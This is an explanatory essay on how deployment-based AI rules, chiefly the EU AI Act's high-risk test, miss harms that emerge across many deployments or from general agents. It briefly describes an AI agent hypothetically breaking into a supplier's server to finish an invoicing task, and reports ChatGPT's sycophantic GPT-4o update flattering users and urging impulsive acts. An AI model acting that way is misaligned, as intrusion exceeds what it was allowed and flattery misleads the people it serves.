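# AI dangers that no single high-risk deployment reveals, and the rules meant to catch them

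## What deployment-based rules are and what they assume

Many laws on artificial intelligence impose duties that depend on how a system is used. A company selling software for a job in which mistakes hurt people must test it, document it and let a human overrule it, while a company selling similar software for a harmless job has few or no duties. The best-known law of this kind is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The European Commission describes it on its *AI Act* page as rules "regarding specific uses of AI". Such laws suit dangers that come from a particular use, but they work less well for systems that have no particular use and for harms that no single use would reveal.

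A program that sorts CVs is easy to classify because employers buy it only to rank job applicants. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications", so anyone who reads the program's label knows that the high-risk rules cover it. *Recital 57* explains that hiring software is on the list because it can affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights as workers. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance adds that it may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. The duties start only on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

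An office agent is hard to judge by its deployment because its use changes with each request. It reads an employee's mail, browses the web and writes code to pursue whatever goal the employee has typed in. It might book travel on Monday and summarise forty job applications on Tuesday, so a regulator would find it in a different setting each day. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. Much depends on the use that the provider has stated, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are an attempt to settle how much.

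### Uses, models and developers

A deployment is one AI system used by one user or organisation for some purpose. The AI Act's term "deployer" is slightly narrower. The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who runs a personal agent on a home computer is not a deployer under the Act, though their use of the agent still counts as a deployment here.

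A deployment-based rule imposes duties that depend on the purpose or setting of the deployment. Texas came close to adopting a broad one, House Bill 1709, which its legislature considered until March 2025. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the bill would have required developers, distributors and larger corporate users to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to things like loans, insurance, schooling or work.

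A capability-based rule covers models according to what they can do, or some proxy for that. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, used computing power as the proxy. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its sponsors later added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Developers of those models would have had to plan against mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Computing power has since become a poor proxy for capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released the same month as the veto, which outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 taxonomy of ways to govern AI models while they run, is one of several recent works that also treat capability as no longer tracking compute at that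 stage.

A developer-based rule, also called entity-based regulation, places duties on a company because of its size or activity. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, general AI models. Gardhouse and colleagues see recent laws in California and New York as moves in this direction, since both tie their heavier duties to characteristics of the developer. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, counted three US states that had enacted laws on safety frameworks for the most advanced models by August 2026.

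Real statutes mix these types. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the AI Act regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. A general-purpose AI model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini, can do many distinct tasks, and other firms can build it into many different products. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with limited human supervision. The office agent runs on a general-purpose model, and the CV sorter may now run on one too, quite possibly the same one.

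### The threshold test

The logic of a deployment-based rule fits on one line. Let d stand for a deployment, r(d) for its risk, and T for a threshold that the legislators choose. The rule imposes duties on d when

r(d) ≥ T

and imposes none when r(d) is lower. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which gives r(d) = p(d) × s(d), though the Act does not prescribe a formula. It also has several thresholds, because it sorts systems into four levels running from minimal risk to unacceptable risk. Each threshold works in the same way.

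Nobody does this sum for every deployment. Legislators did it roughly, in words, for whole categories of use, and wrote down the categories that came out high. Call the stated purpose of a deployment u(d) and the list of high-risk purposes L. Then the working test is close to a lookup: r(d) counts as high when u(d) is in L, and otherwise it does not. (A parallel route covers safety components of regulated products, and this too depends on what the provider intends.)

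The test's function r takes one deployment at a time and has no term for what other deployments are doing. The underlying model affects the result only through its declared purpose, so a weak model and a very strong one get the same result if they run the same CV-sorting product.

A capability-based rule replaces r(d) with a score c(m) for a model m, and a developer-based rule replaces it with a score b(f) for a firm f. Changing what the rule measures does not automatically address dangers that arise from combinations. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of how humans might lose control of AI systems, notes that capability thresholds usually concern one ability at a time and seldom cover a model with moderate levels of two worrying abilities.

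A more basic objection is that r(d) may not exist as a usable quantity. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) draws on the regulation scholar Julia Black to argue that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty, in which neither the probability nor the impact of a bad outcome can be calculated. If this is true of a given technology, the list L records a judgement about which uses matter and to whom, with no estimate behind it. The list can still be a good one, since hiring belongs on it whether or not anyone can quantify unfair rejections. But the lack of an estimate does change how to interpret an omission. A use may be missing from L because somebody examined it and found it safe or because nobody examined it, and the lookup gives the same answer in both cases.

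### Why legislators chose this design

The approach is older than AI. Fry traces its popularity to Britain in the 1990s, where policymakers believed that over-regulation was holding industry back and wanted regulators to spend scarce time and money where they were most needed. Black and Robert Baldwin identified five tasks that regulators must carry out under any such regime: say who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, sort it into categories, and tie the categories to institutions and resources. One of Fry's examples is European meat inspection, in which inspectors need to examine further only the animals or carcasses that show signs of a hazard.

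The European Commission applied the same reasoning in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which the European Parliament has summarized. The proposal aimed to protect safety and fundamental rights while giving investors legal certainty, and it set out a "proportionate risk-based approach". Comments on the proposal in a Council of the EU document include a request for obligations that match the level of possible harm without needlessly hampering innovation. If most AI systems pose little or no risk, as the Commission holds, then imposing obligations on all of them would mostly be wasted effort.

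Enforcement gave legislators another, probably stronger, reason to regulate AI by deployment, because inspectors, courts and case law already exist for many of the uses in question. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, note that regulators were applying sector-specific frameworks to software in employment, credit, housing and public benefits for years before ChatGPT. An employment regulator, for example, can check whether a hiring tool discriminates without a theory of machine intelligence.

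*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists 127 bans, which cluster around manipulation, the protection of children, and rights and justice. In those areas older law already forbids the conduct, names who is bound and provides a way to enforce it, so covering the AI version takes only an amendment. Bans on capabilities have no such precedent in domestic AI law, and only a handful of the jurisdictions have them. The survey counts bans, which are blunter than the testing and paperwork duties of a high-risk regime, and rules that are easy to pass do not always work. Still, the pattern helps explain why a legislature in a hurry would start by regulating uses.

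Deployment-based rules also leave people free to use AI for other purposes, though how free depends on how the rules are drafted. One general-purpose model can both screen tenants and write bedtime stories, and Wang and colleagues argue that a rule aimed at the model cannot account for most of what makes the first use worrying and the second mostly harmless. They call such a rule broad in scope but shallow in substance, and they would still have regulators target uses in most cases. But a rule aimed at uses can also reach too far. Ball and Ramakrishnan read the Texas bill as covering an employer who merely advertises a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

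### What the test takes for granted

The lookup gives sensible answers only if somebody knows the system's purpose in advance, the system stays roughly as it was when it was assessed, any harm can be traced to one deployment, and one party controls that deployment. Gardhouse and colleagues find similar tacit assumptions in the AI Act. A CV sorter comes close to meeting all four conditions.

The test starts with purpose because its other parts depend on it. In the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use that the provider states for it in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This definition is easy to apply to a bank's lending model, an example used by researchers writing for Brookings, a think tank, in January 2024. The model takes fixed inputs and predicts whether an applicant will repay, and it is hard to imagine anyone using it for medical advice. A chatbot's purpose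 is less clear, even within a field as closely regulated as hiring. An employer may use it to score applications, or only to tidy up interviewers' notes. Applicants use it to draft cover letters, and their former managers use it to write references. Scoring applications is plainly recruitment in the Act's sense. The status of the other uses is much less obvious, although they all bear on who gets the job.

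A model is also harder to test without a known purpose. Wang and colleagues explain that a known task gives evaluators a clear target, a limited range of inputs, and results that other evaluators can reproduce. Evaluators of a general-purpose model instead test broad abilities such as reasoning, and those scores are often only weakly related to how well the model performs in a particular office.

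Agents cause the most trouble for the assumption that a system is stable. The Act provides for change by defining a "substantial modification" as an unplanned alteration that affects a system's compliance or its intended purpose. But an agent's risk can rise when its owner connects it to a new tool or account, even if its stated purpose stays the same. The risk can also vary between locations. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, at a loss. With better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the business improved substantially in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then went to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This is an anecdote and the sums were trivial, but an assessor who had watched the system only at Anthropic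 would have misjudged it.

Much of the law depends on tracing harm to its source. Under the Act, providers must report a serious incident when they can establish a causal link to their system or model. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that with an agent, the cause may lie in how the model, an outside tool and the local settings interacted. Even a harm that investigators can trace may look too minor on its own. In a thought experiment from *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), agents commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Law enforcement responds to 10,000 separate cases, and the developer of the model behind them need not face any consequence. Fraud is already a crime, so the law covers each case, but nothing in the process requires anyone to notice what the cases have in common.

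Law can probably do without the assumption of a single controlling party more easily than the other assumptions. Wang and colleagues observe that the developer and the user of a task-specific system often build it together, so both can foresee what might go wrong. A general-purpose model may pass through a firm that retrains it and another that builds it into a product before it reaches an employer. But product liability law has long handled supply chains with many firms by holding everyone in the chain liable and letting them settle who finally pays, and the AI Act treats a user who changes a system's purpose as its provider. A gap remains for companies that make the tools an agent calls on, which are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act and so are governed mostly by private contracts.

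### Where danger can escape

Accumulated harm is small or rare in each deployment but large when added up across all of them. The risk r(d) of every deployment can be below the threshold T even when the total is serious, so it is unclear whether a rule applied to each deployment separately can ever catch the total, or whether someone else has to track it.

Assembled harm comes from combining tasks that each look ordinary on their own. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons working alongside a much weaker model that has some. A rule that clears each system separately may not catch the pair.

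The remaining route is through what a single agent can do, without large numbers or clever combinations. An agent that can write code and reach a network may be able to break into other people's computers, whether it is deployed in a travel agency or a power station. It is unclear whether a rule that depends on the agent's stated purpose can control an ability the agent has in every deployment.

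## How the EU AI Act decides that a system is high-risk

Article 6 of the AI Act sets a legal test based on a system's stated purpose, so the same office agent can be classified as high-risk or not depending on what its seller writes about it. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, an online checklist, breaks the test into six steps, which providers work through themselves under the supervision of national authorities. A provider asks whether the product is an AI system, what its intended purpose is, whether it belongs to a regulated product, whether its use appears in Annex III, whether an exemption applies, and whether a transitional rule delays the duties.

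The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the law behind the checklist when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. It narrowed one route into the high-risk category, changed what companies owe each other when responsibility passes between them, and postponed the duties. Sources disagree about when the legislators passed it. The European Parliament's timeline gives 29 May, but its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) dates Parliament's vote to 16 June, and a Council of the EU voting record dates the Council's vote to 29 June.

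### The system and its purpose

Article 3(1) defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence "physical or virtual environments". The word "infers" excludes software that only follows rules a programmer wrote by hand. Because virtual environments count, an agent qualifies even if it only clicks, types and sends messages. The definition doesn't depend on capability, so it covers both a spam filter and the most capable agent on the market.

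Purpose is harder to determine, because Article 3(12) takes it from the provider's own documents, and for a general agent these may not name particular uses. The European Commission addresses this in paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission deems the intended purpose to include those uses, and the system is high-risk. This applies particularly where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding these uses in the terms of service does not help a provider whose examples or advertising promote them. Any limits must be clear, concrete and the same in every document.

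The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, calls them the best available guide to how authorities will behave. The Commission's checklist referred to them as a draft in September 2026, and no final version seems to have followed.

A provider would have an argument against paragraph 12. Under the Act's definitions, a foreseeable use outside the intended purpose is "reasonably foreseeable misuse", a separate concept with its own duties. Paragraph 12 treats some foreseeable uses as part of the intended purpose when the provider has been vague. The provider could argue that intended purpose under Article 3(12) depends on what it specified, and that it specified nothing about hiring. The Commission could answer that a company advertising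 help with any task has specified all of them. That seems the better reading of such advertising, but it will remain untested until the duties start and somebody goes to court.

### The product route

Under Article 6(1), which the European Commission's *Article 6* page reproduces, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, which include laws on medical devices, toys and lifts. That product must also require a conformity assessment by a third party. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the example of a clinical agent that suggests diagnoses from patient data. If the agent's intended purpose makes it a medical device, its provider must comply with both medical device law and the AI Act.

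The Digital Omnibus narrowed the definition of "safety component". A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems that only assist users, improve performance or add convenience do not count, even inside a regulated product. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies, whatever purpose its provider states. The test rarely covers office software, because an agent on a company laptop is not normally part of a regulated product such as a lift or a pacemaker.

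Machinery has moved to a section of Annex I covering products to which most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to machinery law, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028.

### The listed-use route

The relevant provision for an office agent is Article 6(2), which makes a system high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III. The annex groups these uses into eight areas, and a general agent could receive requests in most of them, depending on the customer.

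| Area in Annex III | One of the listed uses | A request to an office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Recognising emotions | Judge from this video call how angry the customer is |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in water, gas or electricity supply | None likely |
| Education and training | Evaluating what students have learned | Mark these essays |
| Employment | Filtering job applications | Rank these forty CVs |
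| Essential services | Assessing creditworthiness | Work out which of these people can repay a loan |
| Law enforcement | Judging the reliability of evidence | Check this witness statement for the police |
| Migration and borders | Examining visa and asylum applications | Assess this visa file for the immigration office |
| Justice and democracy | Helping a court apply the law to facts | Draft a ruling from this case file |

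None of these lists includes breaking into someone else's network. The critical infrastructure entry covers AI that helps keep a power grid safe, not AI that attacks one, and the law enforcement entries cover tools for the police. Annex III lists tasks that an organisation might openly give to a machine, mostly tasks that involve judging people, and nobody markets an office agent for breaking into networks.

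A system stays on the high-risk list even when a person is in charge of it. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, explains that under the draft guidelines, human involvement cannot change a system's purpose or area of use. A recruiter who reviews every ranking the system produces helps meet the human oversight requirement for high-risk systems, but the system remains high-risk.

### The exemption for minor tasks

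Article 6(3), which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces in its amended form, exempts a system with a listed use from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence a decision. A system can qualify on any of four grounds: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, does preparatory work for an assessment, or looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless there is proper review. An agent that only converts CVs into a common format would have a good case for exemption.

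The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing their personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. Ranking applicants almost certainly counts as profiling. Summarising their applications is less clear. It looks like preparation, but a recruiter who reads only the summaries will never learn what the agent left out. If the agent adds a note on who seems strongest, it is evaluating people. An employee can cause this by adding a few words to the request, without any change to the software.

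Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify for an exemption. They must document the reasoning before the system goes on the market, show it to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register, which its drafters considered crucial for public accountability. A regulator can therefore see which exemptions companies have claimed. But each entry covers only one system, so the database would not reveal what many exempt systems were doing collectively.

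### When a customer changes the purpose

Under Article 25, a company further down the supply chain legally becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies a high-risk system that then remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of any other system so that it becomes high-risk. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) applies this rule to tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT. It reasons that because the user chooses the specific use, the user defines the intended purpose and may take on a provider's obligations.

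DLA Piper's account seems to conflict with paragraph 12 of the guidelines, under which a vendor's loose advertising can make a system high-risk before any customer has used it. The two are compatible if DLA Piper's account applies only to vendors who have properly excluded high-risk uses. A vendor who has not excluded them was the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

The 2026 amendments specify that when a customer becomes the provider, the original vendor must give it technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing. Breaches can now lead to fines. Gardhouse and colleagues think this partly addresses the problem that an agent's risks vary with the tools and setting its customer chooses.

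But the vendor owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor that excludes high-risk uses to stay out of the category will usually have done so. A customer that ignores the exclusion could then be responsible for documenting software that it did not write and cannot inspect. Article 25(4) may help, since it requires suppliers and providers of high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and access that the provider needs, but it is unclear whether this would bind a vendor that had forbidden the use. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

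### One office agent, sold twice

Suppose a company sells the office agent and advertises it for any task at work. The agent is plainly an AI system. It is not a regulated product or a safety component, which rules out the product route. Its advertising sets no limits, and using it to rank applicants or check a customer's credit is feasible and foreseeable. Under the draft guidelines, its purpose therefore extends to those uses, which are in Annex III. The exemption does not apply because ranking people is profiling. So the agent is high-risk for every customer, including a travel agency that only uses it to book flights.

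Once the rules apply, the company must run a risk management process throughout the agent's life, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also have a quality management system, monitor the agent after sale, and report serious incidents. The company can assess its own compliance for most Annex III uses, since only biometric uses may need an outside assessment. Customers' duties include following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the agent.

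Now the company sells the same agent without changing its code. It rewrites the contract, manual and website to describe scheduling, travel, spreadsheets and correspondence, and it excludes hiring, credit, exam marking and the other listed uses in all its customer materials. It also takes down the video of a recruiter drawing up a shortlist, because under the draft guidelines that video alone could defeat the exclusion. If the materials are consistent, this version is not high-risk.

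The remaining duties are light. The company must support its staff's understanding of AI and make sure that people know when they are dealing with a machine. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Act only encourages providers of systems outside the high-risk category to adopt the high-risk requirements. The model inside the agent may have to meet the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models.

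If a customer uses the restricted version to rank applicants anyway, Article 25 may make that customer the provider. It is hard to say what would trigger this change. A management decision to run recruitment through the agent probably would, but a single request from one employee is much less certain to count as a new intended purpose.

Suppose the agent, while reconciling invoices, finds that a file it needs is on a supplier's server and breaks in to get it. Neither sale's intended purpose included this, and no entry in Annex III covers it. Under the unrestricted sale, the provider had to consider foreseeable misuse as part of risk management, but only because the agent could rank CVs. A careful provider might have thought of intrusion. The provider also had to meet the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15, but that mainly concerns protecting the system from outsiders. Under the restricted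 sale, none of the high-risk duties apply, although the agent has the same tools and the same ability to break in. Unauthorised access to computers is a crime across the EU, and the supplier can sue, but prosecution and lawsuits come after the break-in.

### When the duties start

High-risk duties for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for products under Annex I from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The legislators blamed the delay partly on the lack of technical standards, which give providers a practical way to show that they comply. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline, and published the first of the standards, on quality management, in October 2026.

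The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The Digital Omnibus clarifies that a company that lawfully sold even one unit before the relevant date can keep selling others of the same type and model as long as the design stays unchanged. Providers update agents often, so many agents may lose this protection quickly, but the regulation does not specify how large an update must be to count as significant.

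### Where scale enters

Under the rule about single units, a company could sell one copy before the deadline and a million afterwards without taking on any high-risk duties. Numbers do matter when the Commission decides whether to add uses to Annex III under Article 7. The criteria include how widely people use a type of system and whether the harm could affect many of them. The Commission could in principle add a use that slightly harmed each of ten million people because of the total harm.

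The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if it belongs to one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least as great as the uses already there. Adding a ninth area would take new legislation. The Commission must review the list every year, and Parliament or the Council can block an addition by objecting within three months. Intrusion by office agents fits none of the eight areas very well, so the Commission probably could not add it under this power.

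When a provider classifies a system, no step in the checklist concerns how many copies are running. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, the Act's approach comes from an abstract assessment in which the legislators and the Commission set the risk levels and criteria, leaving providers and deployers to judge some of the concrete risk. Anyone who weighs scale does so for a category of use, perhaps years before a particular product exists. If a tenth of Europe's offices later adopt the same agent, its classification does not change.

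Size does affect who supervises a system. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has sole authority over AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, partly because of their reach. With some exceptions, it also supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. For an agent of that kind, the AI Office could notice a pattern that authorities in 27 countries would each have seen only part of. But it enforces the duties that already apply to a system, and very few apply to the restricted office agent.

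### Whether intended purpose suits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues object that intended purpose is a poor test for deciding whether an agent is high-risk. Because an agent's use shifts from task to task, systems with serious effects may fall outside the Act's main duties. They also consider it unsettled whether authorities must accept a provider's description of its agent or may consider how people actually use it. However, they credit the draft guidelines with "much-needed clarity" on general-purpose systems, which offers a reply to their own objection.

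The guidelines narrow the gap, because a company can no longer safely advertise an agent for every purpose and use a disclaimer to exclude the high-risk ones. How much further they go depends on the wording. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a disclaimer alone has no effect wherever the provider's materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. Under the European Commission's more lenient text, the disclaimer fails if the overall presentation provides for or promotes such uses. Almost any office task is feasible for a capable agent, so hardly any exclusion would hold on the stricter reading. On either reading, an authority works from what the provider has written, and paragraph 12 does not provide for the use of records of what the agent has done.

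When an agent does count as high-risk, some of the duties are also hard to apply because they were designed for narrower software. Article 15 requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that many of an agent's tasks have no clear standard of correct output to measure against. A buyer would learn almost nothing from an accuracy figure of 94% for "office work". Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness is closer to the real concern, though it is hard to achieve in practice.

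One recent addition to the Act does not depend only on a system's intended purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Under the Digital Omnibus, a provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to produce such material, or if the system's capabilities make that a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. The maker of a general image generator therefore cannot defend itself by stating a harmless purpose. The legislators could have written a similar rule for agents that can break into networks, but it would have been harder to draft. A provider can train a system to refuse sexual images of real people and lose little of value, whereas the commands that break into a network may be the same ones that its owner's security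 testers run every week.

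## Harm that builds up across many low-risk uses

Under the EU AI Act, a system's class does not depend on how many people use it, so the total harm it does can grow without adding to anyone's duties. In the following illustration, people send a chatbot 50 million requests a day, and each request has a 1-in-10-million chance of leading to serious harm. The law imposes duties only where that chance is at least 1 in 100,000. Every request falls below the threshold by a factor of 100, but the expected total is

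50,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 5 cases a day,

or 1,825 a year.

Testing before release would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million requests. A developer that ran 100,000 test requests would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one case. To be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher than 1 in 10 million, it would need about 30 million requests without a failure.

Legislators could lower the threshold to 1 in 10 million. The rule would then also cover a program with the same risk that handles ten requests a day and might hurt somebody once in 2,700 years. The two products differ only in how much people use them, which a threshold on the risk of a single use doesn't take into account.

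It also leaves out the benefits of scale. The 1,825 cases are a gross figure, because some users would also come to harm if they asked a friend, searched the web or did nothing instead of using a chatbot. If those alternatives led to 2,500 cases a year, the chatbot would reduce harm overall.

### What chatbot companies have counted

The closest real figures come from AI companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at over 800 million people a week, so these percentages correspond to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

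These are counts of people in distress, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress or made it worse. It may have helped some of these users. To estimate harm, one would also need to know how often ChatGPT answered such people badly and how often a bad answer hurt them. On these questions, OpenAI reports only that an update to its GPT-5 model cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the topic.

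Even the distress figures are uncertain, because detectors of rare conditions produce many false alarms. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would make up a third of the 0.15%.

Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring harm. Their team, which included researchers at Anthropic, used an automated tool to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, hand over their moral judgements, or let the AI make personal decisions for them. The most common severe problem, a serious potential to lead users to false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would still mean about 76,000 such conversations.

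The study measured potential harm because the researchers could rarely see what users did next. They did find people who had sent messages drafted by Claude and regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average, so a company that judged its product by customer satisfaction would count them as successes. The share of such conversations seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the team could not establish.

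The eight areas of Annex III do not include personal advice or emotional support, so an all-purpose chatbot would normally be high-risk only if its provider had not excluded a use they do cover, such as ranking job applicants.

### Failures that coincide

An average of five cases a day could mean about five every day, or none for months and then several hundred in an afternoon. The uneven pattern is more likely when many deployments share a model, data or an update, because one fault can then appear in all of them (correlated failure).

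Suppose that N deployments are running, and that each has a probability p of failing on a given day. Let ρ be the correlation between the failures of any two of them, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the number of failures is then

N p(1−p) [1 + (N−1)ρ].

Each deployment contributes p(1−p) to this total, plus ρp(1−p) for every other deployment it might fail alongside. The number of pairs grows with the square of N, so in a large population even a weak correlation accounts for most of the total. Survey statisticians have long used the factor in square brackets. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, divides by it to find how many independent AI models a group of similar ones is equivalent to.

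The table takes N = 10,000 and p = 0.001, again as an illustration. The mean is 10 failures a day in every row.

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of daily failures | Equivalent number of independent deployments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 10.5 | 909 |
| 0.01 | 31.8 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 |

A correlation of 0.01 between failures looks negligible for any two deployments but can matter across 10,000. When one deployment fails, the chance that any particular other one fails on the same day rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. Across all 10,000, this could mean about 7 failures a day on 99 days out of 100 and about 325 on the remaining day. An appeals office that can correct ten wrong benefit decisions a day could not handle 325.

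A case-by-case test cannot detect ρ, because ρ describes a relationship between deployments. An assessor who studies one deployment, however thoroughly, learns only its p, which is 0.001 in every row of the table. Estimating ρ requires watching at least two deployments and recording whether they fail on the same days.

Knowing ρ is not enough either. It would also be 0.01 if about ten deployments failed independently almost every day, but all 10,000 failed together on one day in 100,000. Chen (2026) proves more generally in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often every member of a group fails at once.

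### The GPT-4o update

A shared fault of this kind reached ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI began releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The sycophantic new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, a copy of which is on Longterm Wiki.

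OpenAI had tested several changes separately before combining them. Each had looked beneficial, but the company initially thought that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that earned a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The combined update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

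The episode is weak evidence against testing, because a better test might have caught this fault, and OpenAI has since added one. It is stronger evidence that one developer's decision can change the behaviour of a great many deployments within two days. The people and businesses using ChatGPT had changed nothing. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It did not estimate how many people the update harmed, so the size of the damage is unknown.

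The shared model also made the fault easy to repair. By Sunday 27 April the company had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Nobody could have corrected millions of unrelated programs that fast. Correlation makes failures larger, but developers can notice and undo them more easily. An individual user who got bad advice that weekend could not have known it was part of a pattern.

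### Whether a mix of models would help

Using different models helps customers avoid shared faults only if the models fail on different occasions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public collections. In one, 71 models each answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so errors may become less varied as models improve.

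Studies from 2026 estimate ρ itself. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. This made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of these errors may be reasonable differences of opinion, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which they disagreed.

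Buying models from different developers seems to reduce shared errors only a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) compared pairs drawn from 15 models, reading each model's verdicts from its internal activity. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 across families, while the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of reading the verdicts, that share was slightly higher across families.

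Chen tested a much larger group, 67 models from 21 providers, on 330 mathematics problems. All the models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2% of the total, whereas a calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

These correlations are far higher than the 0.01 in the illustration, but they measure something different. The researchers gave every model the same questions, while two real deployments usually face different requests, so even identical models will often make their mistakes at different times. The studies show that models share weaknesses, but how often those weaknesses matter in many places on the same day depends on what people ask, which none of the four studies measured.

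### The same algorithm at every employer

In hiring, many organisations may use their models to assess the same person, since one person can apply to all of them. Researchers call widespread reliance on a single algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". One bad update or one change in the economy could mislead every organisation that relies on the algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do damage even when nothing unusual happens.

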